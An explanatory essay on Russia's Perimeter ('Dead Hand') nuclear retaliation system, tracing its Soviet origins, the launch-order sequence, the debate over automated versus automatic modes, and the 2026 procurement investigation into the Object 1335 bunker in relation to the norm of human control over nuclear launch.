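# Russia's Perimeter nuclear retaliation system and the norm of human control over launch

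## Why the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate without its leaders

Perimeter is a back-up radio link in the command system of Russia's nuclear forces. The Soviet Union began work on it in 1974 and put it on duty in 1985, so that a launch order could still reach the missiles after a nuclear attack had destroyed normal communications. A command missile, which carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead, takes off and broadcasts the launch order and its codes to any surviving forces. Russia has since replaced the Soviet command missile with newer types, and the link is still in service.

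Many people call Perimeter the Dead Hand, meaning more than a radio link. *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, an explainer from the Russian business news outlet RBC, describes an automated system that fires Russia's missiles once an attack has disabled every command post. In this popular account, a single machine detects the explosions, gets no answer from Moscow and starts the retaliation itself.

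In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Pavel Podvig, an analyst who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, distinguishes Perimeter from the Dead Hand. He describes Perimeter as one of many channels that can carry a launch order, and the Dead Hand as an approach to command in which reserve command posts can issue the order on their own once they have lost contact with the leadership and confirmed an attack. One of those posts is Object 1335, a hardened bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. News stories in September 2026 announced the return of the Dead Hand because this bunker was being upgraded, but Podvig replied that nobody had ever switched the system off.

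Using "Perimeter" for the link and its command missiles, and "the Dead Hand arrangement" for the wider procedure, helps avoid a mistake about human control. Silo missiles that receive a command missile's signal launch automatically, without their crews going through the launch procedure. Someone who reads that "Perimeter is automatic", and who uses the name for the whole procedure, will wrongly conclude that no human decides whether to retaliate. The automatic launch happens after a launch order exists, and it doesn't show who or what issued that order.

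### How Russia's leaders would normally order a launch

Russia does not publish its launch procedure, so outsiders have pieced it together from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 handbook that Podvig edited, says in a note that almost no information about the system exists. The account that follows summarizes the fullest recent reconstruction, which is in Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

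*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the system's two main parts, a network of radars and a set of satellites. The system grades each alarm, from a single target to a massive launch, and sends it to the command centre of the General Staff, which directs the armed forces. The duty officer there contacts the country's leaders over Kavkaz, a dedicated secure network that sets up a conference call. Podvig believes that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff must all be on the call. Their terminals are the nuclear briefcases, called Cheget in Russian.

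If the people on the call agree to act, they use the briefcases to send a preliminary command. In peacetime the combat systems physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connects the links that make a launch possible, but does not itself launch anything. The General Staff then waits for proof of the attack, which would typically be nuclear detonations on the country's own territory. Once there is proof, the leaders can issue the launch order or decline to. Podvig thinks that Soviet leaders might have let a single missile, or even a single explosion, go unanswered, assuming it was an accident. If the leaders give the order, the General Staff sends it with its codes down the chain of command to the missile crews, and to relay stations that pass it on to submarines and bombers.

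It is unclear how many of the briefcases must agree. RBC, citing the state news agency TASS, reports that all three must confirm. Podvig knows of no reliable information on who must take part, though he is almost certain that the Soviet General Secretary could not order a launch alone. According to the handbook chapter, the system would not pass on a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from early warning, so if a leader wanted to strike first, he and the defence minister would both have had to order staff to generate the signal by hand.

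Two false alarms show roughly how far up this chain an error can travel. In September 1983 the satellite system indicated that several missiles were coming from the United States, and the alarm apparently went automatically to the General Staff. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite centre, judged it false after his crew had checked the equipment and the visual picture, and his assessment followed the alarm up the chain. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, which could have led at most to a preliminary command. In January 1995 radar operators reported a Norwegian research rocket as an unidentified missile. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, a duty general sent that alert to the highest levels. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase. Podvig doubts this and suspects that aides demonstrated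 the device to Yeltsin afterwards.

Specialists call this apparatus NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. It consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state directs its nuclear forces. Russia's includes a radar station in the Arctic, the Kavkaz line and the president's briefcase. APLN's *WMD in Asia-Pacific* (2022) stresses how much command depends on communications, which have to carry sensor data up to commanders as well as orders down.

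### Waiting for the attack to arrive

A state that expects a nuclear attack must decide when to fire back. Launch on warning means firing after radar and satellite data indicate an incoming attack but before any warhead has exploded. Strategic missiles fly for 15 to 30 minutes, so leaders have only minutes to decide. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) rates this as the riskiest scenario because a malfunction or a provocation could set it off. Retaliation after ride-out means firing only after the attack has arrived, with the forces that survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which about 15 percent of the mobile launchers were assumed to survive and still be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

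The Soviet Union's decision to ride out a nuclear attack before retaliating grew out of a dispute between missile designers. In the late 1960s, rival design bureaus promoted different missiles, each with its own theory of how to use them, in what insiders called the "small civil war". A high-level commission settled the dispute in favour of hardened silos and a second strike. According to Podvig, planners considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, so the Soviet Union had no pressing need to fire early. It also had no radars far forward of its borders, and those at home would detect incoming missiles too late for the leaders to make a considered decision.

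Sources disagree on whether launch on warning was Soviet policy. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student history paper that relies heavily on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes it as Soviet policy until Perimeter arrived. Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists it among the three types of strike that the Cold War produced, along with the first strike and the retaliatory strike. Podvig's 2001 handbook also treated it as a main Soviet option. He seems to have changed his mind because of handwritten notes on the handbook by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a post on Podvig's website, reproduces the notes. Khromov argued that the American categories did not fit, because from the early 1980s the Soviet Union did prepare to fire while an attack was still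 under way, but the order could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on its soil.

This is one man's testimony, although he was close to the decisions and his account agrees with what is known about the radars. It covers only the Soviet period. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed launch based on warning data, and Podvig leaves open whether practice has changed to match.

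### The fear of losing the leadership

Ride-out has a weak point because a missile protected by concrete still sits in its silo until someone sends the order to launch. A decapitating strike is an attack meant to kill the leadership or cut its communications before it can order retaliation, for example by hitting the Kremlin and the General Staff with a few warheads. Soviet planners were confident that a good part of their missile force would survive a first strike, but the surviving missiles could retaliate only if the launch order reached them.

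Precautions against an unauthorised launch made the Soviet Union more vulnerable to an attack on its leadership. Khromov told Podvig that designers of the command system aimed to make such a launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They concentrated control at the top, but if nobody below the top can launch, an enemy can prevent retaliation by destroying the top command. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that the Soviet system's centralised decision-making could have ruled out retaliation altogether if the leaders and the central command post were gone.

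One remedy is pre-delegation, which means giving subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. A Soviet leader might, for instance, authorise a reserve command post to retaliate if it lost contact with him and its sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. That is the core of the Dead Hand arrangement. The post would still need a way to reach the missiles, which Perimeter in the strict sense provides. Missilery.info, a specialist site that draws on the histories of the design bureaus, traces the project to concern in the early 1970s that the enemy could jam the radio links to the missile forces.

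Popular accounts give a more dramatic explanation. In 2009 the journalist Nicholas Thompson interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarises that article, attributes the system to a belief in Moscow that Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war. Beudot also cites the Pershing II, an American missile in Western Europe that Soviet leaders thought could hit Moscow within about six minutes, and the poor health of those leaders. Konstantin Chernenko, General Secretary from February 1984, spent much of his time in office in hospital.

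These fears were probably real, but they came too late to explain Perimeter's origin. The Soviet Union decided to build the command missile in 1974, while Reagan took office in 1981 and the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany at the end of 1983. Jamming and the dependence on a few people in Moscow were problems from the start. The tensions of the early 1980s may well explain why the leadership kept the project going and wanted it finished.

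### From decree to duty, 1974 to 1985

A government decree of 30 August 1974, number 695-227, assigned development of the command missile to the Yuzhnoye design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk, in Soviet Ukraine. Missilery.info and RBC agree on the decree's number and year. The engineers adapted an existing intercontinental missile, replacing its warheads with a radio transmitter. They had a draft design by December 1975 and first flew the missile on 26 December 1979 with a dummy transmitter. It climbed to about 4,000 kilometres, high enough for its signal to cover a very large area. The military had set aside ten missiles for flight tests but stopped after seven. Six of the tests were successful and one was partly successful.

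The best-known test came in November 1984. RBC, citing the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reports that a command missile took off from near Polotsk in Belarus and transmitted a launch order to Baikonur in Kazakhstan, about 2,500 kilometres away. An RS-20, the heavy intercontinental missile that NATO calls the SS-18, then launched from Baikonur and delivered its dummy warhead to the Kura test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence detected two launches about 40 minutes apart. That interval is plausible, since a command missile can transmit for 20 to 50 minutes.

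This test is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. Beudot, citing Hoffman, confirms the year, but the month and the route come from newspapers. Missilery.info does not mention the test, and it gives two dates for the end of the flight tests, March 1982 in its text and 1986 in its table. It does record, without dates, that command missiles in flight triggered real launches of three types of ballistic missile during the trials. The launch from Polotsk may have been one of these, or a later exercise. Either way, the Soviet Union had shown that one missile could launch another without a crew in between.

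Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985. Missilery.info and RBC both give the month, and Beudot has the same year.

The bunker in the Urals and the radio link began as two projects under separate decisions, which is another reason not to think of the Dead Hand as a single machine. A unit chronology that Podvig published in translation dates the first proposals for a command post with "absolute" protection to between 1975 and 1980. Technical proposals for a backup headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces, called Grot, followed a decision made in February 1981, and construction began under another decision made in January 1982. Work on the site has continued ever since.

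Four decades later, many states hold that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Political declarations and UN texts now express this norm of human control. Russia voted against the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution that demanded such control. It is unclear whether a country that has arranged to retaliate without its leaders can meet the norm, and how far agreement on it extends if Russia will not accept it.

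## How a launch order passes through the system

Whether Perimeter keeps humans in control depends on who does what between the first warning and the launch. Several public accounts of that sequence agree, but largely because they share sources. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, takes its description from Podvig. The exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026) also relies partly on Podvig in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, which summarises an investigation by the Dossier Center, a Russian research group. Podvig draws on a book by Valery Yarynich, the former colonel whom Thompson interviewed. Leonid Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, warns that public knowledge of Perimeter comes from rumours, mostly in the Western media. The order of the steps is better established than the details of the equipment.

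### The preliminary command

The sequence starts with the graded alarm from the early-warning system. People may play a smaller part in producing this alarm than the Petrov episode suggests. According to Ryabikhin, the satellite system's designers first planned a visual channel that would let an operator judge the picture, but it later disappeared. The chief designers argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be in a poor emotional state.

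The country's leaders then send the preliminary command from their briefcases. Ryabikhin writes that codes from two of the three briefcases are enough, while RBC reports that all three must confirm. In both accounts, more than one person has to agree.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, this command closes a physical break that otherwise rules out any accidental or unauthorised launch order. Once the leaders have closed it, only codes and procedures can prevent a launch.

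The preliminary command also seems to serve as the leaders' consent to retaliation without them. The Insider lists three conditions for such retaliation, including advance authorisation by the supreme commander. That authorisation is probably the preliminary command, because Podvig's account contains no other earlier act by the leaders. But The Insider's wording would also fit a standing permission that a president signs in peacetime, which could be years old by the time anyone relied on it.

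### Waiting for an order, and testing for silence

After the preliminary command, crews at the command posts wait. The main post of the Strategic Rocket Forces is in a bunker 30 metres underground at Vlasikha, near Moscow. Ryabikhin reports that four shifts take turns there, in constant contact with almost 6,000 officers on duty at the missile forces' combat posts. If the leaders decide to retaliate and the communication links still work, their launch order goes out through these posts, and Perimeter isn't needed.

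If the links fail, each reserve post checks whether it has lost contact with the leadership and whether there have been nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

The test for lost contact checks communications, so it can't show whether anyone has died. A distant post can't distinguish a president who has been killed from one who is alive in a shelter with every cable cut. Jamming could also produce the same silence. In Thompson's article, the equipment checks the links to the General Staff's war room, while Khodorkovsky describes a loss of contact with both the General Staff and the political leadership. Neither account explains how the post would treat an intermittent link, which seems likely an hour into a nuclear war.

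Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. Former Soviet officials interviewed in the early 1990s also mentioned light sensors. Combining them makes sense because an earthquake shakes the ground without a flash, and a reactor accident releases radiation without a blast wave as large as a nuclear explosion's.

Ryabikhin also repeats a claim, which he labels unconfirmed, that artificial intelligence software runs the central component, which monitors these readings. His footnote cites a Russian military website. The job as Podvig and Thompson describe it doesn't require artificial intelligence, since Soviet engineers of the 1980s could have built a system to compare a handful of sensor readings with fixed thresholds.

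### The reserve post releases the order

Once the leaders have consented and both tests are positive, the reserve post is authorized to issue a launch order with its own codes. In the Soviet system, an officer then had to release the order, but a retired general who worked on the recent upgrade claims that the system can now also work without that step.

Accounts differ on how many people would be in the room. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, paraphrasing Thompson in 2009, said the decision would fall to a single man with a launch button. Thompson himself wrote only of whoever was manning the system at that moment. David Hoffman has described three duty officers in an underground bunker shaped like a globe, and Khodorkovsky also writes of officers in the plural. The number matters because a lone officer would have nobody to question his reading of the instruments. Hoffman's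 version is the most specific, but no published document confirms how many there would be.

The number of posts with this authority is also unclear. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) presents Object 1335 as the post that would send the order to every surviving missile, but Podvig calls it one of many reserve posts, some of them airborne. If there are several posts, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by destroying one mountain post, but more than one crew may have to judge, on partial information, whether Moscow still exists.

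A launch order must first get out of the mountain. According to the unit chronology that Podvig translated, engineers looked for a site where deeply buried antennas would work. In 1981 they measured the conductivity of the rock at Kosvinsky and confirmed what the chronology calls its "radio transparency". The link has carried at least one real launch command. The Dossier Center reports that the order for a Topol-M test in February 2000 passed through Object 1335. The missile left its silo at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and its dummy warhead reached the Kura range.

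### The command missile and the forces it reaches

The reserve post can send the launch order to the missile units over cables and ordinary radio links if these still work. If they don't, it launches one or more command missiles to broadcast the order. A central post can do the same, so leaders who have survived but lost their landlines could also use Perimeter. Soviet planners had considered a version in which the command missiles, once armed, would take off unless a stop order arrived within a set time. They dropped it because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the launch.

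Khodorkovsky lists two mobile successors to the original silo-based command missile: Gorn, which used the Pioneer missile, and Sirena, which used the Topol. Mobility helps because an enemy knows where the silos are and would have good reason to target those that hold command missiles. Data that Russia and the United States exchanged under arms treaties place the Sirena launchers with a regiment near Yurya, in the Kirov region. The next type is Sirena-M, built on the newer Yars missile. Deputy defence minister Alexei Krivoruchko mentioned it in a December 2019 interview with the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*. The plan was to deliver it by 2025, but that does not confirm that it is in service.

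According to Podvig, the signal first went to missile silos, and in later versions of the system also to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. A surviving silo missile that receives it launches automatically, even if everyone in its regiment is dead. In a 2006 exchange with readers of his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig suggested that the same might be true of mobile missiles parked in their garages. Bombers still need crews, so for them the signal is an order that people could in principle disobey.

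Perimeter bypasses the launch crews, and Ryabikhin reports that a new generation of the ordinary command network, due for introduction after 2016, would also send combat orders directly to the launchers. When the order comes from a reserve post, the officers there are the last people who could stop a silo missile from launching.

### The conditions as a formula

The rules are compact enough to write in symbols. Let each letter stand for a statement that is either true or false:

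- P: the leaders have given the preliminary command.
- L: the reserve post has lost contact with the leadership.
- E: sensors have confirmed nuclear explosions on home territory.
- H: a person at the reserve post releases the order.

With ∧ meaning "and", a reserve post issues a launch order only if

**P ∧ L ∧ E ∧ H**

A single false statement is enough to block the order. The leaders can also issue an order themselves. If D stands for that decision and ∨ means "or", the condition for any launch order, from either source, is

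**P ∧ (D ∨ (L ∧ E ∧ H))**

Only the reserve post is required to wait for explosions (E), and it cannot waive that requirement. The leaders may prefer to wait too, but they can change that policy.

P, the preliminary command, stands outside the brackets, so both routes require it. If warheads kill the leaders before they have sent it, P is false, and on this logic the reserve posts are not permitted to retaliate, however many explosions they detect. Although the system is meant to survive the loss of the leadership, it still needs the leaders to send this command while they are alive. Public accounts disagree about when they do so.

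### In the crisis or after the warning

According to Thompson's 2009 article, which relies on Yarynich, a senior official switches the system on during a crisis. Yarynich is a serious witness because, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, he served with the General Staff and helped build Perimeter. Once the system is on, it checks its links to the General Staff if sensors indicate that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil. If the links work and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that officials who could order a counterattack are still alive. If the links are down, launch authority passes immediately to whoever is on duty in the bunker.

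In Podvig's account, the leaders would normally give the preliminary command later, only after the early-warning system has detected a missile attack. Khodorkovsky likewise says the leaders put Perimeter into combat mode once they know of an attack.

The two versions have the same conditions but differ in how long P is true before anything happens and in what the leaders know when they make it true.

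If the leaders give the command at the start of a ten-day crisis, it is in force for 14,400 minutes. If they wait for a warning, it is in force for perhaps 30 minutes, the upper end of a strategic missile's flight time, before explosions either confirm the attack or fail to occur. The early command leaves the system exposed for 480 times as long. During that period, an accidental nuclear explosion and a broken line to Moscow would together meet every launch condition except the officer's decision. The two events are also more likely to coincide in a crisis than in peacetime, because armies at war attack each other's communications and move their own warheads.

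Leaders who wait for a warning have only minutes to act on sensor data that may be wrong, and they may act too late. Soviet leaders expected a Pershing II to arrive in six minutes, which is barely enough time for a conference call, an assessment and the entry of the codes. Giving a command early avoids this time pressure. Leaders would probably have a chance to do so, since *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that almost any scenario for using these weapons begins with a serious international crisis.

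The timing of the preliminary command changes what the leaders are consenting to. They may give it after a warning, in response to a particular attack that they believe is under way. If they give it in a crisis before any warning, they are consenting to retaliation for a future attack and leaving others to recognise it.

Podvig's order of events is the better guide to normal practice. In 1985 a Soviet official complained that too little attention had gone to a proposal for an automatic system that leaders would switch on in a crisis. Podvig presumes that they would have switched it on by giving the preliminary command when the crisis began. If leaders had already done this routinely, there would have been less to propose. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. "In a crisis" can include the minutes after an alarm, and Hoffman describes a leader who switches the system on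 without knowing whether missiles are coming, which suggests that he has just received a warning. But Podvig is describing what "normally" happens, and nothing in his description would physically prevent frightened leaders from giving the command days early.

### One crisis with three outcomes

In this hypothetical example, Russia and NATO have been fighting a conventional war for ten days. The sequence of events is Podvig's, but the times are invented. At 03:00 satellites register launches, and software classifies the alarm as a massive attack. The duty officer at the General Staff calls the leaders. At 03:08 they send the preliminary command from their briefcases, and equipment connects the links that can carry a launch order. P is now true. If the missiles are real, the first will arrive at about 03:25.

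**The leadership survives.** Warheads hit several missile bases at 03:25 but miss the bunker where the president is sheltering. Sensors register the explosions, so E is true. The line to the leadership still works, so L is false, and the officers at the reserve posts have no authority to act. The president and his colleagues now have proof of the attack, and they decide whether to order a full retaliation or none at all. If they order it, the General Staff transmits the order over whatever links remain, and it can launch command missiles to reach units that the attack has cut off.

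**The leadership is lost and explosions are confirmed.** This time the warheads destroy the Kremlin, the General Staff and the president's shelter. Equipment at a reserve post finds no working link to any of them, and sensors confirm nuclear explosions. P, L and E are all true, so authority passes to the officers on duty. They may hesitate, try the lines again or refuse. If they release the order and the ordinary links no longer work, command missiles take off and broadcast it. Surviving silo missiles receive the signal and launch without further human action, while bomber crews receive it as an order and carry it out themselves. The leaders' only part in this launch was the command they gave at 03:08, in response to a warning that had not yet been confirmed.

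**The warning was false.** Nothing explodes at 03:25, so E is false and no reserve post may issue an order, even if a conventional strike has cut its line to Moscow. The leaders see that the expected impacts have not come and stand the forces down. In Thompson's account, the equipment would eventually shut itself off as well, but Podvig's account includes no such timer.

A preliminary command cannot cause a launch on its own, but one sent by mistake can still raise the readiness of missile forces. The command centre of the Rocket Forces made this mistake at least once, in the 1970s. Podvig, citing Yarynich's book, reports that one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others did not react because their commanders were sceptical and recognised the mistake.

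The false alarm would end differently if the leaders had given the preliminary command on the first day of the war. The command would have been in force before 03:00 and would have stayed in force after everyone agreed that the satellites were wrong. If a Russian warhead then exploded by accident on the eleventh day, while the lines to Moscow were down, the officers at the reserve post would have the authority to launch, though no leader had reviewed the evidence that triggered that authority.

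## Whether a person must still release the order

If the leaders are gone and a reserve post has registered both silence from Moscow and nuclear explosions, the system's mode determines whether an officer still has a decision to make. In automated mode (Russian *avtomatizirovanny*), equipment carries out most of the steps, but a person must release the launch order. In automatic mode (*avtomatichesky*), the equipment issues the order itself once someone has enabled it and its conditions are met. In the previous section's notation, the rule for automated mode is P ∧ L ∧ E ∧ H, and the rule for automatic mode is P ∧ L ∧ E.

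A person must still switch on automatic mode, either by giving the preliminary command or by some other step, but the mode removes the chance to reconsider afterwards. An officer who sees the instruments register an explosion can doubt a sensor, try another communication line or wait, whereas automatic mode would not require anyone to approve the order at that point.

English sources use "automated" and "automatic" loosely. In his September 2026 post, Podvig uses "automated mode" for a sequence that needs "no further human input", and in the next paragraph he calls the same thing "automatic mode". Bruce Blair (2014), an American specialist on nuclear command, wrote that the Soviet dead hand "automated retaliation", which could describe either mode. The label matters less than what an author says the people in the bunker have to do. It also matters whether the author means that the system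 could run without them or that it did, because equipment may have a mode that nobody has ever selected.

### A complaint from 1985

The oldest evidence is an internal paper of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee on making the strategic forces more effective. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department that oversaw the defence industry, wrote it in 1985. Podvig published an extract on his website in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). Belyakov complained that officials had neglected a very important proposal to create a "fully automated" retaliatory system, by which he clearly meant an automatic one. He wrote that the top command would activate it in a crisis and that the Soviet Union would notify the adversary.

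Podvig enjoyed the remark in parentheses because in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* the Soviet doomsday machine deters no one, as its builders have kept it secret. The rest of the sentence is better evidence of whether the Soviet forces had such a system. Belyakov was writing for colleagues in the year Perimeter went on duty, and his job would have made him aware of a system like the one he wanted. If he was still lobbying for it, the Soviet forces were almost certainly not operating one.

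The paper doesn't establish what happened after 1985, and it doesn't rule out that the equipment already in service could have run without an officer if someone had chosen to run it that way.

### Testimony from the 1990s

The most direct claim that no person was needed for the final step comes from Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired colonel-general who had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces and responsible for their control systems. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes a record of an interview with him in Moscow in December 1992. Korobushin said that a system called the Dead Hand would launch every remaining missile even if an attack had destroyed all the leaders and every nuclear command centre. He said that light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command missiles, with "no need for anyone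 to push a button". When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was off and was to be activated only during a crisis.

General Korobushin was in a position to know, and if every command centre is destroyed, no reserve crew is left to decide anything. But the record is a summary based on notes from a conversation of about an hour. He had just been told of an American directive on nuclear targeting and was explaining to an American visitor why it would have been futile, so he had a reason to make the system sound unstoppable. His remark about the button also comes directly after his description of the command missiles, so he may have been thinking of the silo crews, whom the signal does bypass.

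Another participant, Vitalii Kataev, unintentionally cast doubt on Korobushin's safeguard that the system is switched on "only during a crisis". Kataev, who had worked in the Central Committee's defence department, said that his colleagues regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and organised night shifts so that somebody was always on duty. Perimeter was not yet in service then, but if officials could treat several years as one long crisis, they might also leave the system on for a long time.

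The wider public learned of the system in October 1993 from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, an article Blair wrote for the New York Times while at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The New York Times's own report on his findings, carried in the Roanoke Times (1993), mentions scores of long interviews with officers in charge of the Russian arsenal. It adds that some American intelligence analysts thought the system unlikely but possible.

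In Blair's account, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the unlock codes and lets the station act on its own. When devices there register a break in communications and nuclear explosions nearby, the apparatus forms the launch order. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated".

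The phrase about mechanical procedures doesn't settle whether a person must still release the order. If the order can't leave the station until the team acts, the system is in automated mode, however little judgement the team exercises. If the team only keeps the machinery running, the system is automatic. Blair did not say what would happen if the team's members refused.

Blair's main evidence, the test of November 1984, doesn't show whether a person must release the order. He writes that the General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad and that a radio station near Moscow sent the order to the command missile, but he doesn't say whether a person at the station released the order. He also says the missile took off from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia, while *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* says it took off from near Polotsk.

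According to Khodorkovsky, Blair's source was Valery Yarynich, who later clarified that people in a protected post decided whether to send a command missile's order. Yarynich also made his case in a New York Times article, "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch", and published a book on nuclear command in 2003. The book describes how most commanders ignored a mistaken preliminary command, which shows that he valued people's ability to disregard an error.

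Yarynich could be less clear in conversation. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* reprints the opening of Thompson's 2009 article, in which Yarynich praises the system because "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Given his other statements, he probably meant that no single person has to bear all the responsibility, although the quote alone could mean that a machine has taken over the decision.

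Yarynich had helped build the system, so his account of the Soviet version carries a lot of weight, but it can seem better corroborated than it is because so many later accounts repeat it. Thompson relied on him, and said in a radio interview with Guy Raz (2009) that the power to launch would pass to "some junior official in a bunker". David Hoffman also drew on Yarynich for *The Dead Hand*, published the same year, which says that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic machine and rejected it in favour of one with duty officers in the bunker. Beudot takes the three officers from Hoffman. The notes to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* cite Blair and two 1994 works by Yarynich. Belyakov's paper is more useful as a check because it is independent of Yarynich and fits what he said.

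The 2001 handbook chapter held that Perimeter needed a human order, but it did not rule out an automatic option. After describing the timer design that Soviet planners rejected, it suggests that a "guaranteed launch feature" may have been one of the functions reserved for a superhardened command centre at Yamantau, another mountain in the Urals, where the General Staff was building a reserve post.

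### What Russian officials have confirmed

Russian officials have acknowledged the system several times without explaining how the decision to launch is made. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed that Perimeter existed and was on duty. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) cites his statement as official recognition. As the serving commander, he knew the facts but had no reason to disclose the crew's role.

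In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel-general who led the Main Staff of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces from 1994 to 1996, gave an interview about Russian nuclear doctrine. According to the blog Russian Defense Policy, the news agency Interfax reported in its headline on the interview that Perimeter had been modernised.

President Putin came closest to mentioning the bunker. The Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV (2026) quotes him telling military commanders in November 2020 that a great deal depended on whether control systems could survive and keep working in combat. He then referred to a report he had received on the creation of an "absolutely protected" command post for the strategic nuclear forces. He did not name the site, but he was probably talking about Kosvinsky. The unit chronology that Podvig published in translation describes Object 1335 in almost the same words, as a command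 post of "absolute" protection, and 2020 was one of the two busiest years of construction there. Putin spoke about what the post could withstand and gave no hint of what the officers inside would do.

In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, mentioned the Dead Hand in a social media post addressed to Donald Trump. LB.ua lists this beside Karakayev's statement, but it is much weaker evidence because Medvedev was making a threat, and he could use the popular legend for that whether or not it was accurate.

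The government's newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, is no more reliable on this question. An article on 27 September 2026 called Perimeter a system of automatic retaliation and said that AI-based software decides whether to launch the command missiles. It also described a timer mode that closely resembles the design Soviet planners rejected. It ends by quoting one of the developers, "Vladimir Yarynin", who appears to be Valery Yarynich with his name garbled. The article's account of Perimeter reads like a retelling of popular accounts, and nothing in it suggests that the Defence Ministry supplied the details.

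### The purchases for Object 1335

The article in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* was a response to an investigation that Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center had published a day earlier. During 2024 Danwatch had collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database. It used computer scripts and a network of servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus, because the authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access. Among the documents were thousands of orders for Object 1335 placed between 2018 and 2024. LB.ua gives the main quantities:

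| Item | Amount bought |
|---|---|
| Steel | at least 22,000 tonnes |
| Cement | more than 56,500 tonnes |
| Electric cable | about 600 km |
| Electrical substations | 21 |
| Ventilation units | 182 |
| Heavy machines | 95 |
| Cooling equipment (2019) | about 5 megawatts |

The Insider puts the steel at about 20,000 tonnes and reports that purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. In 2020 alone, contractors used 361 kilometres of cable and 5,429 light fittings. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers. The main exit is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exit. Satellite images show a new road and large heaps of excavated rock.

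The journalists established from procurement records that Russia had greatly enlarged a bunker and equipped it to filter radioactive dust from the air. They think the cooling equipment may remove heat from communications gear and computers that can run continuously, as one would expect in a command post. But the records contain nothing about the crew's role, including whether the launch circuit requires an officer's key.

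Inshe TV reports that many unnamed military analysts believe the Kremlin left the tenders public as a signal to the West. Danwatch's difficulties in collecting them suggest otherwise, because the government kept trying to close the database.

Danwatch announced that Russia had "reactivated" the system, and wrote that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant. This part of the investigation is weak. According to the Dossier Center, Danwatch's partner, the order for the February 2000 Topol-M test launch went through that bunker. Podvig, who is quoted in the Dossier Center's own article, notes that it does not use the word "reactivated".

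### Khalin's two modes

The investigators' evidence about the crew comes from the writings of retired officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major-general, helped develop Perimeter in the 1970s and led its modernisation between 2005 and 2010. According to the Belarusian news site Charter 97 (2026), which summarises the investigation, Khalin said that Putin signed a secret decree in May 2005 for a new control component. Engineers had tested it by 2010, and it then went to Object 1335.

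Khalin published his recollections in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper. In 2022, according to The Insider, he wrote that work was under way at the site to place Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. In 2026 he wrote that the site had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". In one of his articles he wrote, in Podvig's translation, that Russia's leaders could now retaliate "both in automated and in automatic mode".

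Khalin uses both Russian terms in one phrase, so he is deliberately contrasting a mode that needs an officer with one that doesn't, and this can't be another case of loose wording. He led the work on the component in question, so he should know what its designers intended. But no other insider with comparable knowledge of the upgrade has publicly confirmed his claim, and no published technical document confirms it.

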